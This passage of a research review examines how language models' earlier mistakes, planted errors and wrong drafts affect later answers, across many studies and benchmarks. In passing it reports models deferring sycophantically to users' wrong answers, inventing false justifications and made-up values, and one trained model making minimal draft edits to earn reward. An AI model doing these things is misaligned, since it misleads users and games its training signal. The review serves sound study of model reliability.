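Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add at once with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 all failed at two. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, managed over 2,100.

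A model that adds thousands of values in writing has its intermediate totals in its context throughout the turn. These results therefore suggest that thinking models can work from a lot of their own output without losing accuracy. But the score depends only on the final sum, so a model that made no mistakes scores the same as one that made several and corrected them.

The number of turns also mattered separately from the number of steps. When the total number of steps was fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer long ones. Gemma3-12B did best with the fewest and the most turns, and badly in between. More turns put more of a model's own answers in the history, but self-conditioning alone would not produce Gemma's pattern.

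### What counts as a planted error

A mistake in a running sum can be represented in more than one way. The table uses values from the prompt that Sinha and colleagues published. Both altered histories have a wrong total at the second word.

| Word and value | Correct history | Error, then the true total again | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| coach, −31 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
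| doubt, −64 | −7 | −7 | −4 |
| cable, −32 | −39 | −39 | −36 |
| Wrong totals | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong updates | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

If the history returns to the true total after an error, the return is a second faulty update, because −7 does not follow from 60. If the history carries the error forward, most of its totals are wrong although only one update is. An induced error rate of 25 percent could describe either history, depending on whether it is the share of wrong totals or of faulty updates. The difference matters because a model should respond to faulty updates if it treats its history as evidence of careless arithmetic, but to wrong totals if it compares them with the true ones.

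The size of the errors could matter as well, and the paper does not give it. A total that is off by 10 looks like a carrying mistake, while a random number does not look like the result of a sum at all. Some evidence suggests that an error can do harm without being plausible. In the multiple-choice tests in *Pigeonholing*, presenting a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's earlier answer lowered accuracy. However, the model was answering the same question again, so it could go wrong just by copying that answer.

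A history with many errors may also shift the model to a different task. If all 99 earlier totals are wrong, the model might produce any number in the right format instead of adding. The instructions and the three solved examples still show correct addition, but the wrong totals far outnumber them. This behavior would still meet the definition of self-conditioning, but it would be a poor guide to how the model behaves after two or three errors of its own, so low induced error rates are more informative about ordinary use than high ones. Experimenters could test this explanation by making every planted update exactly 1 too high and checking whether the model's new errors are also 1 too high.

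### Scoring a model that recovers the true total

Suppose the last planted total is −36, the true total is −39 and the next word is "alone", which is worth 46. Turn accuracy counts 10 (−36 + 46) as correct, but a model that added up all the words again would write 7, the right answer to the original question. Sinha and colleagues do not explain how they scored answers like 7. If they marked them wrong, a model that corrected the planted error would appear to be self-conditioning.

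This is unlikely to explain the result for models without reasoning, because they could not reliably add even two values in one turn, let alone recalculate a total from 100. Thinking models could have recalculated it, so the meaning of their flat line depends on the scoring. Under the strict rule, high accuracy after a wrong history shows that they accepted the last total and added to it correctly. Under a rule that also accepted the true total, some of them might have been repairing the error. Their reasoning does not refer to earlier turns, which makes it more likely that they accepted the last total.

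### Comparison with natural errors

Errors that models make on their own also cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9 percent for reasoning steps that follow an error and 3.1 percent for those that follow a correct step. Self-conditioning would produce a difference in this direction, but differences in difficulty could too. Suppose errors never influence one another, but the error rate per step is 2 percent in 90 percent of reasoning traces and 16 percent in the rest. The error rate would then be 8.6 percent after an error and 3.2 percent after a correct step, almost the same as in the real data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises the same concern about much of the evidence from agents, because nobody assigned the errors at random.

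One way around this is to let a model build up its own history, then compare the results with those from a correct history of the same task. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) did this with nine models that wrote a controller's radio messages over 36 turns. With the most detailed prompt, messages based on the model's own history drifted away from the real ones within ten turns and did not recover, while messages based on the true history stayed equally close to the real ones throughout. With simpler prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results. Across all prompts, the gain from using the true history was not statistically significant on the main measure of similarity.

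These results suggest that a model's own mistakes can build up, but that whether they do depends heavily on the prompt. The true history also showed the models how real controllers phrase things, so the results don't measure self-conditioning alone. After seeing real messages that mention wind and air pressure, the models began to include such details and made up the values. Their average score for avoiding invented facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4. A correct history can therefore increase some errors, though this is less likely in a running sum, where the dictionary supplies every number.

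### A planted error that persists without causing new ones

A counter is a simpler running total, and it shows how an inherited error can look like a growing problem. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and a random token, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Its earlier answers stayed in the history. Without interference, the counter was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs, and again in a repeat on a second machine.

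Serval then planted a single error at about step 100 by adding 10 to the counter in the model's latest answer in the history. Without reminders, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the correct number before each message brought it back to the true count within two steps.

This is an inherited error, since a model that writes 111 after 110 has counted correctly even if the true number is 101. The model was also instructed to carry the count forward, so continuing from the last number was reasonable.

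The result does not contradict Sinha and colleagues, because one faulty step in a history of 100 is a very low induced error rate, and adding 1 is so easy that a large relative increase in the error rate could go unnoticed in 20 runs. Serval similarly points to the difference between the tasks, since a running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at each turn.

In another ledger experiment, errors carried over from earlier lines greatly inflated the error count. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message, and the chance of a first counter error was only about 0.7 percent per step. But once the counter was wrong it rarely recovered, so 63 percent of all lines had a wrong count.

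Accuracy on the ledger also fell because the task gets harder as the number of codes to remember grows, which has little to do with past mistakes. The rate of first errors in recognizing duplicates rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate still rose, from about 0.1 to 1.3 percent on one machine and from 0.1 to 1.2 percent on the other. The second-half figures are rough because each rests on only five errors. Some repeats in the second half referred to records from 150 or 300 steps earlier. When the earlier record was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed duplicates no more often late in a run than early on. In the running sum, each step stays about equally hard, so a decline is easier to interpret.

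Larger models did better with duplicates. After step 173, the rate of first errors was 1.3 percent per step for Qwen3-8B, 0.16 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.05 percent for the 32-billion one. Results for the counter tracked model size less consistently. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with a 4-billion model, in none with the 8- and 14-billion models, and in 2 with the 32-billion one. These comparisons involved no planted errors, so they measure general reliability, not sensitivity to earlier mistakes.

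### Inherited errors in longer procedures

In some more demanding tasks, most wrong steps are also inherited from an earlier error. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had models carry out MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. Every failed run had a single original error, which corrupted the rest of the calculation. Few of these errors came from the arithmetic. Most came from the model that kept track of the intermediate values, for example when it put them in the wrong order. One error, a jump from 40 to 48, recurred at the same place in several failed runs, which suggests that the chance of failure is not the same at every step and that something in the task at that place causes the error.

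*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in data analysis. For GPT-5.4, 52 percent of failures involved keeping track of earlier work, and the share was higher for other models. In the largest group of these failures, the turn was correct in itself but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. An AI system classified the failures, and people checked its work.

### Newer models and tasks with lasting effects

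The running sum differs from most practical work because its total exists only in the conversation. When an agent enters a wrong value in a database, the value stays there even if someone corrects the agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this situation by stopping agents that had just entered a wrong value, editing the history, and letting GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point.

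In one version, they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, although the wrong value remained in place. The share of remaining targets that the models got right fell from 50 to 44 percent. In another version, they left the error visible and added a note with the correct value. The share rose to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note without useful content. Removing visible errors from the history therefore does not always help. It helped in the running sum, where the corrected totals were true, but the rewritten agent history was wrong about what remained to be done. The histories also came from different sources, because both models in the agent experiment were continuing other models' work instead of their own.

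No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the planted-error running sum on newer models, and the closest results come from different tasks. *Pigeonholing* planted wrong replies in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found large drops in performance, but it asked the same problem again instead of a new one. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a Python program step by step, with one chance to fix each failure. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered most often, but some smaller models that completed only moderately long chains also recovered well. The models learned from tests when a step had failed, so these recovery rates do not show how they would respond to a mistake that nobody had pointed out.

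## Experiments that show a model a failed attempt at the same problem

In the running sum, the model has something new to do each turn. But people often ask a model to retry a question it got wrong, with the failed attempt still in the conversation. Automated refinement programs also feed a model its last answer and prompt it for a better one. Two research groups tested this in 2026, and both found that a failed attempt usually makes the next one worse. Thinking models also lost accuracy, which seems to conflict with the stable results that Sinha and colleagues got from such models.

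### Drafts from capable models

Cheng and colleagues use the term "contextual drag" for the loss of accuracy relative to a fresh start. They measured it in 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems. Four sets came from the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT, and the other four covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), short computer programs (CRUXEval) and an arithmetic puzzle, the Game of 24.

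The failed attempts, or drafts, were wrong solutions that models had actually produced. For each set, the researchers ran the eight open models and collected the wrong solutions of the three that scored best, without the hidden reasoning. They kept only problems on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 to 21 problems in each competition set, 132 in GPQA, 569 in MMLU and 653 in the Game of 24. Each model then answered every problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. The prompt instructed the model to go through the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake, say whether the draft was correct, and then write a full solution.

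| Model and problem set | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2024 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| Nemotron-32B, MMLU | 67.3% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

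For the open models, the effect is too large and widespread to be an accident of small samples, since it also appears in the sets with hundreds of problems. More attempts did not make up for it. With five tries at each AIME 2024 problem, GPT-OSS-20B solved 83 percent of the problems at least once without a draft and 40 percent with one.

There is much less evidence on frontier models, because the researchers ran them only on the 60 competition problems to save money. GPT-5's drop on AIME 2025 amounts to 12 answers out of 208, and its average across all 60 problems fell from 86.0 to 82.8 percent. In a set of ten problems, one problem going from always solved to never solved lowers the score by 10 points. The Gemini results may contain a copying error, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have identical scores in all three AIME 2025 conditions and in several other places.

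Larger models did not always handle a wrong draft better. On AIME 2024, one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 25 points and Qwen3-32B's by 24. In the GPT-OSS family, the larger model lost 22.5 points and the smaller one lost 34. The few gains were on HMMT 2024, for Qwen3-8B and a small Llama model, which both had low scores without a draft. A wrong draft by a stronger model may still contain ideas that a weak model would not have found.

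Relying on drafts may still be reasonable in general. When the draft was correct, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1 percent on the AIME 2024 problems. Based on these figures, drafts would raise its average score if more than about 62 percent of them were correct. The experiment shows the model only wrong drafts, so it measures how much relying on a draft lowers the score when the draft is wrong.

GPT-OSS-20B also supplied none of the drafts, and neither did GPT-5 or the Gemini models, so all the errors these models saw came from other models. The three models that supplied drafts saw a mixture of their own and others' work.

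### How new answers resemble the draft

A model may score lower because it reused the draft's mistakes or merely because the draft distracted it, and the score alone does not show which. Cheng and colleagues looked for reuse in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or relabels one node.

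Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the failed draft is ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4, which makes 10. The correct solution ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 changes one operation, so its distance from the draft is 1. Another correct solution, ((1 × 2) × 3) × 4, changes all three operations, so its distance is 3. A short distance therefore shows that an answer resembles the failed draft, but not that the answer is wrong.

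The baseline is the distance between a draft and the answers a model gives without seeing it. With the draft in the context, all the models tested gave answers closer to it. This also happened with two drafts, and after the researchers deleted the sentence in the prompt that invited the model to reuse sound ideas.

The average distance between the answers and the draft can fall because every answer shifts a little toward the draft or because some answers copy it exactly. Copying is unlikely to be the full explanation, because answers were generally closer to the draft than fresh answers were even when the model had declared the draft incorrect and so had little reason to copy it whole.

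### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

A warning should fix the problem if models fail only because they do not notice the error. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. From the responses given without a warning, they also selected those in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. In a separate test, they removed the instruction to inspect the draft. The results on AIME 2024 differed considerably between models.

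| Model | No draft | Told to inspect the draft | Not told to inspect | Draft labeled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 43.8% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

The label raised the scores of Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-32B, but not to their original levels. It made no difference for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with it. The labeled prompt still included an instruction to search the draft for its mistake, which seems to cause a large part of the GPT-OSS models' losses. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B regained more than two thirds of the score it had lost on AIME 2024, and 17 to 28 points on each of the four competition sets. Its fall from 51.9 to 17.5 percent therefore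 came from both the wrong draft and the instruction to inspect it.

Telling a model to inspect the draft sometimes helps. On the science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 34.2 percent with that instruction and 22.7 percent without it. These questions are multiple choice, so a model that does not check the draft can copy its answer. On the general-knowledge questions, several models did better with a wrong draft that was labeled as wrong than with no draft at all, probably because the label rules out one of the options. Nemotron-32B, for example, rose from 67.2 to 80.3 percent.

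The last column of the table overstates recovery. A model is more likely to spot the error on problems it understands and in attempts that are going well, so the responses where it does would have had a higher success rate anyway. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. Even with this selection in its favor, GPT-OSS-20B scored 23 points below its fresh attempts.

Another possible cause is that the draft adds material to the context, whether or not it contains errors. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models write shorter chains of thought when the context contains additional material, and that asking them for more effort does not reverse the change. To separate this effect from that of the errors, an experimenter could replace the wrong draft with an equally long text unrelated to the problem.

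### A model's own attempts

Repeated refinement comes closer to self-conditioning, because the model works from its own output. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer a problem, put the answer back in the context as a draft, and repeated the cycle. Averaged over 16 runs, the model's accuracy gradually declined, while majority voting among independent attempts steadily improved it. The drafts could be right or wrong, and the model spoiled more right ones than it fixed wrong ones. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-20B because wrong drafts severely reduced its accuracy, so the decline may not be typical.

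*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that refinement mixes together, sticking to a wrong answer and failing to find the right one. It uses rebuses, picture puzzles that encode a word or phrase in images and the arrangement of characters. The researchers looked for moments when a model favored a wrong answer and had just identified a clue that did not fit. From there, they had the model continue both with all its earlier reasoning and with only the puzzle and a standardized note of the evidence and the conflict.

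| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The earlier reasoning clearly made the models more likely to keep their wrong answers. But removing it led to only five more correct answers in 60 cases and two more in 44, because a model that changed its wrong answer usually gave another wrong one. In these cases, most of the failures come from the difficulty of the puzzle, and the context mainly determines which wrong answer the model gives. However, in comparison cases where the model had been heading toward the right answer, removing its reasoning led to more errors.

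This result differs from the large losses in the draft experiment partly because the two studies chose their cases differently. Cheng and colleagues selected problems that strong models sometimes solve, so a model had a fair chance of solving them without the draft, whereas Guo and colleagues selected moments when the model was already failing.

*FoE* (2026) describes one way a model's errors can persist during a long chain of thought. Later solutions reuse a wrong value or assumption from an earlier one, and fixing a later error typically does not prevent new ones while the original error remains in the context. A draft solution to the same problem contains many such values and assumptions that the model could reuse.

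### A bare wrong answer is enough

*Pigeonholing* shows that a wrong final answer can mislead a model even without a full solution. In the mathematics test, the context contained only a question about shapes and a wrong final answer. The researchers either put that answer in two earlier assistant turns or had the user write "I think the correct answer is" before it. The wrong answer was the model's most common mistake, or a random whole number if the model had made no mistakes. The test used 43 problems, with 50 attempts at each.

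| Model | No earlier answer | Wrong answer in two assistant turns | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

The paper's headline figure is a 38 percent drop in mathematics relative to each model's starting score, which is an average drop of about 21 percentage points. The drop varied widely across models. GPT-4.1 lost nearly two thirds of its score after the assistant errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6 percent. The 50 attempts vary little because the researchers used a temperature of 0.1, so they add less certainty than a reader might expect from that many attempts.

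The corresponding relative drop for coding is 40 percent, an average of 36 percent after five wrong assistant turns and 45 percent after a wrong suggestion from the user. The researchers used 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try. Both conditions used the same problems, so the comparison is fair, but it applies only to problems that a model finds hard. Relative drops also look large when the starting score is low. For example, a fall from 20 to 12 percent is a 40 percent drop but only 8 percentage points.

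Repeating the error more times lowered accuracy further. The researchers measured this in detail on three small open models with six multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B fell from 65.1 percent with no error to 58.8 percent with one and 49.3 percent with five. For Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 41.2 percent to 24.2 and then 15.7. The wrong answer was the same each time, so these results don't separate the effect of more errors from the effect of more copies of the same text. Five different wrong answers might have a different effect.

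Copying explains much of the damage. On a question with four options, a model that picked among the three wrong ones at random would match the planted error a third of the time. Across seven small models, between 45 and 87 percent of wrong answers matched the planted error after two planted errors, and between 75 and 99 percent did after ten. The planted options were random, so a model often adopted an answer it would not have favored otherwise.

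Models appear to follow an earlier answer whether or not it is correct. The small models' choices narrowed about as much when the repeated answer was right as when it was wrong. In programming, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was shown a correct but unusual solution five times and then produced the identical program in all 50 attempts for three of five problems.

### Whether it matters whose error it is

In mathematics, an error presented as the user's lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score three times as much as one presented as the model's own. GPT-4.1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell slightly more when the error was presented as their own. But the assistant's error appeared twice and the user's only once, which biases the comparison toward finding the assistant's error more harmful.

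The small models can be compared after a single user error and a single assistant error, and on average they scored lower after the user's. Qwen3-4B scored 50.0 percent after a user error and 58.8 percent after an assistant error, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.2 and 48.1 percent. The order can reverse on a particular test. On the science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 36.4 percent after a user error and 22.2 percent after an assistant error.

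On matters of opinion, earlier assistant replies influenced the models more than the user did. *Pigeonholing* asked the three frontier models for a yes or no on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers may track their staff. The models departed from their usual answer less than 5 percent of the time when the context contained no stance, 18 percent when the user strongly asserted the opposite view, and 28 percent when two earlier assistant replies did.

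Self-conditioning covers only cases where a model continues a pattern in its own earlier replies. A model that adopts a user's wrong answer may instead be deferring to the user, a tendency known as sycophancy, so the losses after user errors should not be counted as evidence of self-conditioning. The draft experiment is hard to classify because Cheng and colleagues put the draft inside the user's message and did not say who had written it.

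None of these experiments isolates the effect of authorship. To do that, an experiment would need to show a model the same wrong solution the same number of times, presented as the model's own work, as the user's, and as a third party's. It would need to do this both with mistakes the model made and with mistakes others made.

### Why thinking models ignored wrong totals but not wrong drafts

Sinha and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both tested Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, the models were about as accurate after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct history. In Cheng and colleagues' draft experiment, they lost 24 or 25 points on AIME 2024. Since both teams used the same model family, the difference in results probably comes from the design of the experiments.

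| | Running sum | Contextual drag | *Pigeonholing*, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | A new step | The same problem again | The same problem again |
| Error in the context | Bare totals | A full written solution | A bare answer |
| Told to inspect it | No | Yes | No |
| Origin of the error | Artificial | Often another model | Usually the model's own common mistake |
| Compared with | A correct history | No draft | No earlier answer |
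| Reusing the error counts as | Correct, if the new step is right | Wrong | Wrong |

The last row may matter most. Suppose a thinking model uses whatever result is already in the conversation without checking it. In the running sum, it would add correctly to the wrong total, which turn accuracy counts as a success. In the draft experiment, it would calculate correctly from a wrong intermediate result and fail. The same behavior would make the model look immune to earlier mistakes in one experiment and severely affected by them in the other.

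On this reading, much of contextual drag resembles inherited error more than self-conditioning in the strict sense. The Game of 24 answers that stayed close to the draft fit this reading, as do the options that the small models copied. But reuse may not explain everything. GPT-OSS-20B did poorly even when it had rejected the draft, and it is unknown whether it still used some of the draft's steps or reasoned less well.

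Asking the same question again also makes it easier for a model to reuse the earlier answer, because a failed draft ends with a complete answer to that question, unlike a wrong total from turn 50, which couldn't serve as the answer at turn 100. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) offers some support from training. A model trained with wrong drafts of the same problem tended to stay near the draft and make small edits until it earned the reward, a pattern described in the paper as an anchoring trap. Training with wrong drafts of different problems avoided this and led to better results on most of the reported tests. This is only indirect evidence about how a finished model reacts to a draft, because the experiments studied what a model learns over many rounds of training.

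The length of the failed attempt seems less important. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, lost about 27 points after seeing a bare wrong answer in *Pigeonholing* and at most 5 after seeing one full draft of a competition problem. A full draft gives a model steps to check. But the problems differed, the bare answer appeared twice, and the researchers capped Gemini's reasoning at 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few to rework the problem.

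The instruction to inspect the draft makes a large difference for the GPT-OSS models, but Qwen3-32B scored nearly the same on AIME 2024 with and without it, so the instruction does not resolve the conflict either. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that prompting models to check their own answers did not fully remove self-conditioning.

The difficulty of the problems probably contributes. On easy additions, a thinking model's error rate can rise too little to notice, but on competition problems that a model solves about half the time, a small push toward a wrong approach can change many answers.

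A variant of the running-sum task could test the explanation based on reuse. After a history of wrong totals, the experimenter would ask a thinking model either to add the next value or to state again what the total was at an earlier turn. If the model adds correctly but repeats the old wrong total, the two sets of results agree, and thinking models are robust to earlier errors only when the task does not require them to recheck the earlier answers.

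## Experiments on errors within a single answer or chain of thought

A model can also make a mistake partway through a single reply, and a mistake at the start can affect the rest of the answer before anyone can point it out.

### False explanations for a wrong answer

In 2023, chatbots usually answered a yes-or-no question first and explained the answer afterwards. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, used this tendency to test whether a wrong answer leads to further false statements, which they called hallucination snowballing. They wrote three sets of 500 questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. A language model can't reliably work out such answers in the single computation that produces the first token,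 but GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 96 percent of the time, and ChatGPT 98 percent.

ChatGPT answered 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17 percent. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

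Many of the false claims therefore did not come from missing knowledge. The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because every claim was false and a model that tends to answer "no" would reject most of them anyway. The questions also left the models little choice. A prime number has no true factorization, so a model that had answered "No" could only invent one or retract its answer.

Other wrong answers come from missing knowledge, as with the obscure facts that Sadi and colleagues tested. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) covers 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47 percent of the instruction-tuned models' false answers, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. This share rose with model size, which suggests that missing knowledge accounts for a smaller share of larger models' errors.

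Asking the 2023 models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10 percent for primes and 30 percent for flights. But about 95 percent of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong contained false claims of the same kind.

Thinking models don't have to commit to an answer in their first word, but they can still settle on one early in their reasoning. In tests of eight reasoning models, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that between 17 and 48 percent of the tokens came after the first candidate answer, and that this extra text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

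### False claims in longer answers

An answer about a person or subject may contain dozens of claims, so researchers can measure how often one false claim follows another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) did this for Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

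Over the same range, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74 to 29 percent. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives the rate after an unsupported claim, which is about 80 percent for the small model and 50 percent for the larger one. The larger model's errors cluster more strongly, but it still errs less often after a mistake than the small model does.

Chakrabarti reports that the rate of false claims grows by a larger proportion between the start and end of an answer in bigger models, and concludes that bigger models are less reliable. The absolute rates do not support describing them that way. The table shows the starting rates on one question set, LongFact++, and end rates calculated from the reported proportional increases.

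| Qwen3 model | False claims at the start | False claims at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 9 points |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 23 points |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 20 points |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 17 points |

The largest model has the lowest error rate throughout, and a medium-sized one has the greatest rise in percentage points. The rise may be unrelated to earlier errors if models state the best-known facts first. Difficulty could also explain part of the clustering of errors, since neighboring claims often concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti compared only answers with both true and false claims, which controls for the difficulty of the whole subject but not of a single passage.

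### Bad beginnings

Experiments on chains of thought can control for difficulty by giving a model the start of a failed attempt and letting it continue. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with each model's own failures on AIME 2024. The researchers chose ten wrong answers to ten problems that the model sometimes solved, kept the first 15 percent of each and generated 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than from a fresh start, both for QwQ-32B and for smaller R1-Distill models, which learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. The paper calls this effect the "prefix dominance trap".

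Ten problems per model give only a rough estimate. The first 15 percent of a failed attempt may also contain no mistake, only an unpromising approach. The result therefore shows that a model has trouble recovering from a start that usually leads to failure, which is a broader effect than self-conditioning.

The chance of recovery can drop abruptly. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B attempts at AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 continuations from each. In the examples it presents, the success rate was high at the early points, then fell sharply and stayed low. Some decline is unavoidable because each attempt ends in a wrong answer, but a sudden drop suggests that one stretch of reasoning caused most of it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors in a small R1-Distill model often appeared early,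 but that the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the same point.

A failed approach can keep influencing a model after the model has abandoned it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deleted failed branches from partial chains of thought and found that two models then reached the right answer roughly 8 to 14 percent more often. Replacing the branches with short summaries helped less. Since summaries also make the context much shorter, the benefit of deletion probably doesn't come from reduced length alone.

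### One wrong number at the start

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller change in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took a model's correct written solution to an AIME problem, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the calculation, for example from 113 to 103. Both versions ended with "Alternatively", which prompts the model to consider another approach.

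| Model | Accuracy, correct start | Accuracy, altered start | Tokens written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | About 950 and 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | About 7,900 and 8,100 |

The 66-point gap for the R1-Distill model exaggerates the harm, because the correct version reveals the answer. According to *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, the same model solves about 51 percent of AIME 2024 and 38 percent of AIME 2025 problems from a fresh start. The altered number therefore probably lowered its accuracy by far less than 66 points, although the sets of problems may differ. Qwen3-8B wrote more than seven times as much after the planted text and followed it less closely, whether that text was right or wrong.

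Liao and colleagues built LaBoR, a test of 53 competition problems, to compare continuing from a faulty opening with starting fresh. Each problem comes with a faulty opening, on average 1,355 tokens long, from which neither of two R1-Distill models had recovered. Seven of the eight open reasoning models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points when they had to continue from this opening, which amounts to only two to six answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the most accurate model, lost nothing.

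Further training did not make the models more robust on this test. Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS are both further-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and solved many more problems from a fresh start. But they lost about 9.5 points after a faulty opening, compared with 3.7 for the original, although their higher starting accuracy also left more room for a drop.

### Recognizing a bad thought and recovering from it

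A model that continues a bad line of reasoning may be unable to see the problem, or may see it when asked but not act on it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested these abilities separately in five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four types of planted text:

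- **Uninformative:** filler such as "let me break this down", with no content.
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about an unrelated question.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect:** a wrong solution to the right question, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

When the researchers asked whether a text was helpful, most models correctly rejected the first three types, and larger models did better. All the models were poor at recognizing incorrect solutions, and much worse at this than at solving the questions.

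The researchers then placed the same texts at the start of the models' reasoning. Without these texts, every model's average accuracy was above 70 percent. All four types lowered accuracy, by up to 92 percent of a model's original score. The models could identify irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly and still fail to abandon it. They were poor at both identifying and abandoning incorrect solutions.

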